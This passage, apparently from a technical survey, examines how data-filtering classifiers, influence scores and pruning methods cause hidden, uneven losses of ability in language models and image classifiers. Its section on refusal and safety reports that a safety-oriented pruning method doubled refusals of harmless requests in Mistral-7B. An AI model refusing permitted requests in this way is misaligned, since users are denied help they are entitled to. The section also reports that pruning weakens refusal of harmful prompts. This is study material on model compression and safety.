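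In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how filters score African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use. They ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web texts in this variety and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores. Length may explain some of the gap, because these texts were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that longer articles scored higher.

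Deas and colleagues also estimated how much African American Language remains in large training collections. The share ranged from 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in the heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu. The collections also differ in their sources, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

The estimates are rough. Annotators who speak African American Language found recognisable features of it in fewer than half of the C4 texts that the automatic detector had flagged. They judged that 51% of the texts with these features in the filtered version of C4 were probably not by native speakers. Some were marketing posts that imitated the dialect. Keeping more of the flagged text would therefore not necessarily teach a model how speakers of the dialect write.

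C4's developers also used a blocklist to remove any page that contained a banned word. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Anyone can read a blocklist and take words off it, but a scoring classifier's preferences are spread over many learned weights, so researchers need an audit to find them.

Developers often filter collections of captioned images with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image and a caption match, and discard the lowest-rated pairs. In 2024, Hong and colleagues audited this kind of filtering in DataComp, a project for building such collections. According to Lucy and colleagues, the audit found that the filtering excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

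### What the trained models lost

The audits by Gururangan, Lucy, Deas and their colleagues examined text but did not train language models on the text that remained, so they cannot show whether a model lost an ability. Researchers who do train models usually report averages, which often favour filtering. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights did better when trained on filtered rather than unfiltered text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better after several passes over a small, strictly filtered set than after one pass over a larger, less filtered one.

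Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the opposite when text was scarce and computing power plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models on the sample and on each filtered version, then measured the models' loss, or how badly they predicted text, on three collections of cleaner English text. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, but a model with 15 million weights did not.

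This does not contradict the German result, which came from comparing repeated passes over filtered text with a single pass over the larger set. With bigger samples, Mohri and colleagues' models needed several passes before the unfiltered text did better. They estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would require about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. Filtering therefore still makes sense for most developers. Mohri and colleagues' main comparison also varies both the amount and the choice of text, so it does not isolate the effect of the scores.

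Nait Saada and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections, each large enough to train on without repeating text, so the unfiltered model serves as a random control. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers then divided KnowledgePile, one of their sets of reference text, into ten parts by classifier score and measured how well the models predicted each part.

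As filtering became stricter, predictions improved on the highest-scoring tenth of the text that the researchers had chosen as good, and became much worse on the lowest-scoring tenth. Over all of that text, strict filtering could give worse predictions than no filtering, even as benchmark accuracy rose.

Nait Saada and colleagues think this filtering helps, because the low-scoring reference text probably resembles noisy web pages and is less like the benchmarks. That explains the rise in accuracy, but a science test cannot show whether the neglected text was valuable for something else.

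Experiments that deliberately remove a subject from the training data show how large a hidden loss can be. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered out medical text, and the resulting models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents made the models slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. An evaluation without medical questions would have missed almost all of the damage.

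A shortage of text can also delay an ability without preventing it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), models with a billion weights trained on only 3% of the usual text about a subject. They acquired the related skills only after their loss on other text had fallen further than usual, by an extra 0.62 nats for astronomy, 0.97 for the programming language Rust and 0.29 for Chinese. The delay for Rust was long, since a fall of 0.97 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.6 times as much probability as before, on a geometric average.

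Both studies removed text by subject, so they do not show how often a quality classifier removes a subject this thoroughly. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) addresses the audits' concerns more closely. It kept the top 10% of documents and tested the resulting models on regional and cultural knowledge as well as general benchmarks. Those tests would not show whether a model had become worse at a dialect of English.

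### How an influence score chooses examples

After the first stage of training, developers fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good responses. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects these pairs with an influence score, which estimates how much each candidate would help the model on a few examples of the target ability.

A training step on candidate z moves the weights against its gradient. To a first approximation, the loss on target example z′ then changes by

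Δℓ(z′) ≈ −η · ⟨∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

where η is the size of the step and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so the dot product favours them. LESS avoids this by comparing only the directions, using checkpoints from a brief trial run:

Inf(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

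Here θᵢ is the set of weights after epoch i, ηᵢ is the average step size in that epoch, and Γ is the candidate's gradient as rescaled by Adam, the usual training algorithm. If the target has several subtasks, LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask, scores the candidate against each average, and uses the highest score. It then keeps the top 5% of candidates. Training on that 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples often produced a better model than training on the whole pool.

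The score does not measure whether a candidate helps or harms abilities absent from the target set. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0), and the second coordinate affects only an ability absent from that set. Candidates with gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3) both score 0.8, although they have opposite effects on that ability. A candidate with gradient (0, 5) scores 0 even if it would teach the ability well.

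Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* that LESS can neglect abilities even when the target set includes them. They chose equal numbers of target examples from seven tests, selected part of an instruction collection, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on that part. The tests cover programming (HumanEval and MBPP), logical reasoning (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM-Plus and MATH) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The table gives scores in percent when each method kept 10% of the data. RDS selects examples whose internal representations resemble those of the target examples, and BIDS is the method the researchers designed to fix this neglect.

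| Test | Random | LESS | RDS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.8 | 44.7 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| MBPP | 50.6 | 51.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 |
| BBH | 65.0 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Plus | 43.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 45.1 |
| MATH | 24.0 | 24.3 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| IFEval | 17.8 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Average | 44.9 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 46.0 |

The averages for LESS and random selection differ by only half a point, but LESS did 3.0 points worse on logical reasoning. It also trailed by 2.0 to 2.1 points on that test when 5% or 15% of the data was kept. The gap on HumanEval is less certain, because that test has only 164 problems. RDS did better than random selection on programming and worse on mathematics.

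Dai and colleagues trace the imbalance to the scale of the scores. Influence scores were much higher on average for MMLU than for BBH, so LESS chose many examples for their effect on MMLU, but accuracy on MMLU did not improve.

Because all seven abilities were in the target set, this experiment does not measure the loss of an ability outside it. Han and Huang (2026) provide indirect evidence in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, using scores that involve no target task. They compared five ways to select 10% of an instruction collection, including their own score, which measures how much an example helps a model as a demonstration in the prompt. With Mistral-7B and the WizardLM collection, all five selections gave MMLU accuracy about 4 to 5 points higher than the full collection did, but accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems was about 3 to 5 points lower. The comparison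 has no random 10% subset, so the loss in mathematics may come from the smaller amount of data.

### Balancing the selection

BIDS first puts the influence scores on a common scale. For each target example, it subtracts the average influence of all candidates and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose influence on one task averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and influence on another averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. LESS would rank a candidate that scores 0.010 on the first task above one that scores 0.003 on the second. After rescaling, the first candidate scores 0 because it is average for its task, and the second scores 4 because it is four standard deviations above average.

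BIDS then adds examples one at a time. At each step it picks the candidate whose influence on some target example most exceeds the average influence of those already selected:

utility of candidate i = maxⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − average of Aₖⱼ over the selected examples k)

where Aᵢⱼ is the rescaled influence of candidate i on target example j. Once the selection covers a task well, further examples for that task gain less. With 15% of the data and four epochs of training, BIDS averaged 47.1%, slightly above the 46.9% that the model reached on all the data. The balance was still imperfect. With 15% of the data and the standard length of training, BIDS scored 63.7% on logical reasoning, against 65.2% for random selection.

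Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* that ranking examples one by one can concentrate a cybersecurity model's training on a few skills. Their method gives each target example a fixed weight to divide among the candidates, with more going to those with similar gradients, and ranks candidates by the total weight they receive. Even an unusual target example therefore gives its full weight to some candidates, and near-duplicate candidates have to split the weight between them. Tian and colleagues report better results than existing selection methods on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

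Both methods balance only the abilities that the target examples represent. Han and Huang use a simpler constraint that needs no target set. They go down the ranking and skip any example whose text is too similar to one already selected. This leaves room for kinds of instruction that nobody thought to list, but the lowest-scoring kinds still come last and may not fit in the budget.

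## Removing individual weights

An engineer can shrink a trained model by setting individual weights to zero. Hardware and software that skip the zeros then need less memory and computation. The scores that rank weights are simple enough to work out by hand, so it is easy to see what they leave out.

### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value and removes the smallest weights. It needs no calibration data and worked well on earlier, smaller networks, but it works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (*SparseGPT*, 2023) found that magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of the weights in OPT-175B, which has 175 billion, before the model lost accuracy, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

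The inputs to the weights are a likely reason. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models have a few internal features with values about 100 times the typical size. Magnitude pruning ignores them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

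Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over every token of the calibration data. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, and removes the same share of each output's weights.

Take one output with four weights:

| Weight | Input size | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
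| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

To remove half of the weights, magnitude pruning drops 0.3 and 0.1, while Wanda drops 0.8 and −0.5. If the calibration data were a single token with these inputs, the full output would be 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.5. The output would be 0.6 after magnitude pruning and 1.9 after Wanda.

How well Wanda chooses which weights to remove depends on the calibration data. If text in another language produces the inputs 1, 6, 0 and 0, the full output is 0.8 − 3.0 = −2.2, but the Wanda-pruned output is zero. Adding a little of that text to the calibration data may not help. Over 10,000 tokens, an input that equals 10 on one token and zero on the rest has a size of 10, while an input that equals 0.2 on every token has a size of 20.

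Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT estimates how much a layer's output would change if it removed a weight and adjusted the remaining weights to compensate as well as possible. It removes the weights with the smallest estimates and adjusts the rest. Sun and colleagues show that this estimate reduces to the square of Wanda's score if one ignores correlations between inputs.

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods by removing half the weights of several models and averaging accuracy over seven tasks. LLaMA-7B fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. The much larger LLaMA-2-70B fell from 67.1% to 60.9% with magnitude pruning, but Wanda and SparseGPT barely changed its average accuracy, leaving it at 67.0% and 67.3%.

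### Where pruned image classifiers disagree

Researchers had already seen averages like these hide changes in image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each of several levels of magnitude pruning. They removed weights gradually during training so the networks could adapt.

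A test image is a "pruning identified exemplar" if the label that the unpruned networks chose most often differs from the label that the pruned networks chose most often. The definition does not depend on the correct label, so these exemplars also include images whose most common label becomes correct after pruning.

| Weights removed | Average accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | Images in the set |
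|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 637 | 5,136 |

The third column counts classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would pass this test by chance, so chance could account for most of the 68 at the lowest level, but it cannot explain 637. On average, the classes that lost ground lost more than the others gained.

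Hooker and colleagues also tested networks whose weights they had only rounded to 16 bits, which gives a baseline for the image counts. These networks had an accuracy of 76.65% and disagreed with the unpruned ones on 2,019 images, more than the networks that had lost 30% of their weights did. At low levels of pruning, then, many of the images counted are probably borderline ones on which any two groups of networks might disagree. At 90% pruning, the count is two and a half times as high as it is for rounding.

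The researchers asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 images from inside and outside the set. The volunteers judged that 44% of the images in the set required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the images outside it. They found several objects in 59% of the images in the set and 40% of the others, and a wrong or inadequate label on 20% and 9% respectively. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a picture of a canoe and a paddle, for example, has two reasonable labels. The set from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contained a disproportionate number of people with uncommon attributes.

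Pruning also reduced accuracy more on damaged images than on clean ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on clean images by 5% of its original value, but on images with scattered black and white pixels it lowered accuracy by 40%, from 42.2% to 25.3%. Hooker and colleagues did not test random pruning, so we can't tell from their results how much of this was due to ranking weights by size and how much to removing so many.

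### Why some groups lose more

An explanation from Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, puts more of the blame on removal. They measure how much pruning raises the average loss J on the examples Dₐ that belong to group a:

R(a) = J(θ′; Dₐ) − J(θ; Dₐ)

where θ is the original set of weights and θ′ the pruned one. They then prove an upper limit on this increase:

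R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · ‖θ′ − θ‖ + ½ · λ(Hₐ) · ‖θ′ − θ‖² + smaller terms

The gradient gₐ is the slope of the group's loss at the trained weights, and λ(Hₐ) is the largest curvature, or how fast that slope can change. If either is large, a small change in the weights can raise the group's loss a lot.

Small groups tend to have steep slopes. Training ends where the slope of the average loss is roughly zero, but each group's own slope need not be. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ examples,

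n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ = 0, so ‖g₂‖ / ‖g₁‖ = n₁ / n₂

If the first group supplies 90% of the data, the second group's gradient is nine times as large as the first's. Curvature depends partly on the model's confidence. With two classes, each example adds to the upper limit on curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one class. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so uncertain examples can add about 25 times as much as confident ones.

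The remaining quantity, ‖θ′ − θ‖, is the same for every group. Its square is the sum of the squares of the removed weights, so magnitude pruning makes it as small as possible for a given number of removals. But the score contains no information about gₐ or Hₐ. Random removal would move the weights further without changing gₐ or Hₐ, which suggests that it would put the same groups at risk. The formula gives only a limit, and a group's actual loss also depends on the direction the weights move in.

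Tran and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in a network they trained to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. White people made up 42% of the data and the group labelled "Others" made up 7%. As they pruned more weights by size, accuracy on the white group held steady and then rose, while accuracy on "Others" dropped drastically.

They repair this by training the pruned network further while pushing each group's loss towards the overall average, which requires group labels. In a test across age groups with 90% of the weights removed, the method narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points. It also lowered average accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%, a larger drop than class quotas caused when they raised worst-class accuracy in pruned image collections. With 70% of the weights removed, the gap widened slightly, from 15.2 to 16.3 points.

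### Calibration coverage

The calibration data used by Wanda and SparseGPT is another source of uneven loss. For example, Xu and colleagues found that models lost coding ability when the calibration data was web text. The table adds other abilities and calibration texts, and shows the percentage of each ability that LLaMA-3.1-8B retained after 60% of its weights were removed. MetaMath is a collection of mathematical problems with solutions, and both mixtures include text for all four abilities.

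| Method | Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | C4 web text | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| SparseGPT | Code-heavy mixture | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| SparseGPT | Equal mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Wanda | C4 web text | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Wanda | Equal mixture | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
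| Magnitude | None | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

With SparseGPT, the choice of calibration text changed average commonsense accuracy by no more than 2.85 points, as noted earlier, but that average covers just two tests. On mathematics, the model kept 52.2% of its original performance when calibrated with MetaMath and 14.5% with C4. The method and the number of removed weights were the same, so the difference comes from the calibration text.

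Calibration data that protected one ability preserved less of another. General retention was 14.5 points lower with MetaMath than with C4, and mathematical retention was 14.4 points lower with the equal mixture than with MetaMath. None of the 15 single sources tested preserved all four abilities well. An average over all four can hide these differences. With Wanda, four single sources differed by less than one point in overall retention but by about seven points on general tasks and on code.

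The equal mixture might have done well because it resembles the tests, so Xu and colleagues repeated the SparseGPT comparison on tests that shared no task with the calibration data or the main tests. The mixture still gave 64.4% overall retention, against 44.4% for C4. Teams without suitable text can generate it with the original model. A selection of generated text balanced across the four abilities gave 57.1% on the main tests, close to the 58.8% for the equal mixture of real text.

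### Uneven losses between languages

Xu and colleagues tested only English. Wen and colleagues used Wanda, calibrated on C4, to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested the model in nine languages. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili, so an English-only test would have missed the large loss in Swahili.

Some of the Swahili loss was recoverable. On a fixed subset of questions, adding one worked example to the prompt shrank the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. When the pruned model's most likely answer was wrong, ten random samples included a correct one for 59% of the Swahili questions but only 12% of the Bengali and Telugu ones. Pruning may have removed more of the model's knowledge in Bengali and Telugu.

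Calibrating on a balanced set of languages improved both written and multiple-choice answers but left the gap between the two scores almost unchanged, at 43.6 to 43.8 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that calibration does not solve the problem of answers the model can recognise but not write. However, the size of that gap is a poor measure of pruning damage, because the original model already scored about 90% on multiple choice and 47% in writing.

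Pruning also hurt languages other than English in other experiments, but the languages that suffered most differed. *M-Wanda* (2025) tested Llama models of several sizes and found that they predicted text substantially worse when Wanda removed 50% of the weights instead of 45%, especially in underrepresented languages. Prediction of English text did not worsen this sharply when the calibration data was in English, so removing the customary 50% may be too much for a multilingual model.

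*UniComp* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 83.7 on knowledge and 68.2 on multilingual tasks after pruning with Wanda, but finds no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data. With GPTQ, which stores weights less precisely instead of removing them, the model scored 99.9 and 90.1. Some of the multilingual loss therefore occurs even when no weights are removed.

### Refusal and safety data

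Ordinary web text contains little that a model would refuse, so a score based on it is unlikely to rank the weights behind refusal highly. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in dynamic pruning, which chooses what to remove anew for each batch of prompts. The paper's baseline runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead to estimate the activations, then removes whole input channels, or columns of a weight matrix, using a score that combines weight size and input size much as Wanda does.

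The researchers measured how accurately the pruned model refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. At a 30% pruning ratio, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 62.4% in their table but 57.5% in their text.

The alignment-aware version compares each prompt's activations with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks more like the harmful ones, the method first keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then fills the remaining places by the ordinary score. Accuracy rose to 74.1%. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it rose from 82.0% to 85.8%.

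A comparison with random pruning helps to explain the loss. In the model that gained most from the alignment-aware score, the refusal rate was 32% with random pruning, 38% with the ordinary score and 57% with the alignment-aware one. The ordinary score protected refusal only slightly better than chance, although a different choice of the same number of channels protected it better. The protection depends on recognising a harmful prompt from its activations, so it could fail on a disguised request.

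Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, use safety data to decide what to remove. They collect safe and unsafe responses from the model itself, compute a Wanda-style score on the response tokens of each kind, and divide:

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight that scores 6 on unsafe responses and 2 on safe ones gets a ratio of about 3, while one that scores 60 and 50 gets 1.2. The method removes the weights with the highest ratios, which spares weights that matter for both kinds of response.

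After about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights were removed, unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. However, refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a general quality rating fell from 8.07 to 7.13. The safe responses in the scoring data evidently did not prevent the additional refusals of harmless requests.

The removal procedure matters as well as the importance score. Those results came from removing weights in small steps, rescoring after each step and comparing several possible removal sequences. When Si and colleagues removed 3% uniformly in a single pass, the quality rating fell sharply to 2.70 and 11.2% of answers were still unsafe.

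The effect on refusal may also depend on the model's earlier training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning weights tied to harmful output raised refusal in models with alignment training and lowered it in models without it. The paper lists Mistral-Instruct as having no explicit safety training, so the increase in refusal that Si and colleagues found in a Mistral model does not fit this pattern well.

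### How much a better score can recover

Changing the score can save an ability if a different selection of the same number of weights would have kept it. The results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often that is possible. The table gives retention averaged over the four abilities for LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned with SparseGPT. The last column divides the gain from the equal mixture by the loss under C4.

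| Weights removed | C4 (%) | Equal mixture (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3 | 97.9 | 69% |
| 40% | 81.7 | 91.3 | 53% |
| 50% | 62.1 | 79.3 | 45% |
| 60% | 40.0 | 58.8 | 31% |

Better calibration recovered most of a small loss and less than a third of a large one. These shares overstate what ranking alone can do, because SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights. With Wanda, which does not, the equal mixture recovered 6% of the loss on this model and 27% on Qwen2.5-7B when 60% of the weights were removed. Another score might recover more, but a smaller budget would still leave it fewer weights to preserve every ability.

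At that point a smaller model may be the better choice. Sun and colleagues found that large models with half their weights removed often beat small intact ones on the seven tasks they tested. In the multilingual tests in *M-Wanda*, however, a Llama model with 8 billion weights did no better after half were removed than an intact model with 3 billion.

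## Dropping whole layers

Setting individual weights to zero rarely makes a model faster on ordinary hardware, which still multiplies by the zeros. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), a model ran at 0.96 times its original speed with half its weights removed, and at 1.22 times with four whole layers removed. Deleting a layer is also simple, because its input can go straight to the next layer.

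### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by how much each one turns the vectors that pass through it. Their score, Block Influence, is

BIᵢ = 1 − E[ xᵢ · xᵢ₊₁ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖) ]

where xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i, xᵢ₊₁ is the vector that leaves it, and E is an average over the tokens of the calibration text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

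Block Influence doesn't account for what later layers do with a layer's change to its input. A layer whose input and output have a cosine similarity of 0.99 scores 0.01, so it will be among the first removed. But if its output vector has length 1, the component at right angles to the input has length √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14. If a later layer uses only that component and multiplies it by 50, the result is 7 with the earlier layer in place and 0 without it.

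Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that removing the lowest-ranked layer can make a model that answered everything correctly answer everything wrongly. Such a model exists for any labelled dataset and any choice of that layer's score above zero, however small. In their construction, later layers amplify the tiny change this layer makes, while the other layers earn high scores by making large changes that never affect the answer.

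Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, has a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. In the middle layers of three models, the strength of the correlation between the score and the accuracy lost was 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. The loss also depended on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematical dataset and about 1% on a programming one, but Block Influence ranked the layers similarly whatever text the researchers used.

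The score also tends to fall with depth for reasons unrelated to what a layer has learned. Men and colleagues show this for models with random weights. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the running total. After 4 layers the total has length 2, and the next layer scores 1 − √(4/5) = 0.11. After 25 layers it has length 5, and the next layer scores 1 − √(25/26) = 0.02. The earlier layer scores about five times as high, although both add vectors of the same length.

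### The first results

Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama-2-7B and kept 86% of its average score over 13 tests. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. Its score on XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Because XSum was only one of the 13 tests, that loss lowered the average by just 1.4 points. The larger Llama-2-13B kept 17.6 of its 23.5 points on XSum. Men and colleagues reported the problem and suspected that errors accumulate as a model generates text.

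Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in nearly the same direction, then gave the models a little recovery training on web text. Llama-2 models kept their MMLU accuracy until 45 to 55% of the layers were gone, and Qwen models until about 20%. Beyond those points, accuracy dropped abruptly to chance. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell with any amount of pruning.

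Part of the HellaSwag loss came from the score used to choose the layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers of LLaMA-3-8B to remove by the accuracy lost on HellaSwag's training questions, they could remove 22% of the layers and keep accuracy above 75%. On GSM8K, they could remove only two layers with little damage.

As with weight pruning, the results depend on the test format even when the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on MMLU. When they only compared the probabilities of the answer options, just the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in score.

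### Recovery training on a single GPU

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues tested how much lost writing ability could be restored by training with limited compute. They removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four instruction-tuned models. For recovery training, they took the prompts from a public instruction collection and replaced the supplied responses with new ones written by the unpruned model. They then trained the pruned model on these using QLoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so one 80-gigabyte GPU was enough.

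The table shows retention in percent after Block Influence pruning and this training. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests, and the written column averages the four tests to its right. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 45.5 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
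| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 46.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 42.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

Llama kept 32.2% of its written performance when trained on the collection's original responses, and about twice as much when trained on responses from the unpruned model.

The researchers then made the conditions as favourable as they could for recovering mathematical ability. They had each unpruned model generate eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the weights of the pruned models on these solutions. Llama rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5% on the GSM8K test, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against an original 89.4%, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%. Incorrect training solutions may help explain Mistral's shortfall, since only 42.6% of its solutions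 were correct, but they don't explain the shortfalls of Llama and Qwen, whose solutions were 86.0% and 94.3% correct.

More data shifted the loss between tasks more than it reduced it. With a million self-generated responses, about ten times the usual number, Qwen's retention rose from 32.9% to 53.6% on GSM8K but fell from 39.8% to 26.1% on MBPP+ and from 86.1% to 71.5% on XSum. Its average across tasks with written answers rose from 46.8% to 48.0%.

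### Arithmetic and brackets

Pruned models tend to repeat themselves, but a loss of fluency may not fully explain their poor written answers. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, fluency and accuracy often didn't decline together. Without layer 24, Mistral rambled on after giving a valid answer, yet its accuracy held up. Removing certain layers took away most of Qwen's and Llama's ability in mathematics and coding but left their text largely readable. One pruned model set out a word problem correctly and then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364.

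To test arithmetic without any writing, the researchers gave models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with a single-digit answer, and checked whether the right digit had the highest probability as the very next token. The average over three models fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with training. For Qwen, they also let the model write its answer freely:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Next digit only | Written answer |
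|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |
| Pruned and retrained | 74% | 59% |

Writing lowered scores by 15 or 16 points at every stage. The 59-point fall in the first column occurred without any writing, so accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation.

Brackets in code gave a similar result. To close a bracket correctly, a model must keep track of whether it was round, square or curly, and removing Qwen's layer 23 sharply increased mismatched parentheses. In a controlled test on 200 short Python expressions, each missing one closing bracket, Qwen supplied the right one 85% of the time before pruning, 40% after pruning and 49.5% after recovery training. Picking one of the three kinds at random would be right about a third of the time.

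Calculation errors explain only part of the lost accuracy in mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues had a language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Faulty reasoning alone accounted for 67 of the original model's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's. Calculation errors, with or without faulty reasoning, accounted for 15 and 28. But the pruned model got 70.6% of the test wrong, while the original got 10.6% wrong. Reasoning errors without a calculation error therefore rose from about 7% of all problems to about 47%, and problems with a calculation error rose from under 2% to about 20%.

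### Layers that mathematics depends on

Some layers matter far more for mathematics than for recalling facts. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) switched off one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off a critical layer, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, reduced mathematical accuracy by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30%, apart from some damage at the ends of the network. The first layers are needed to produce coherent text of any kind.

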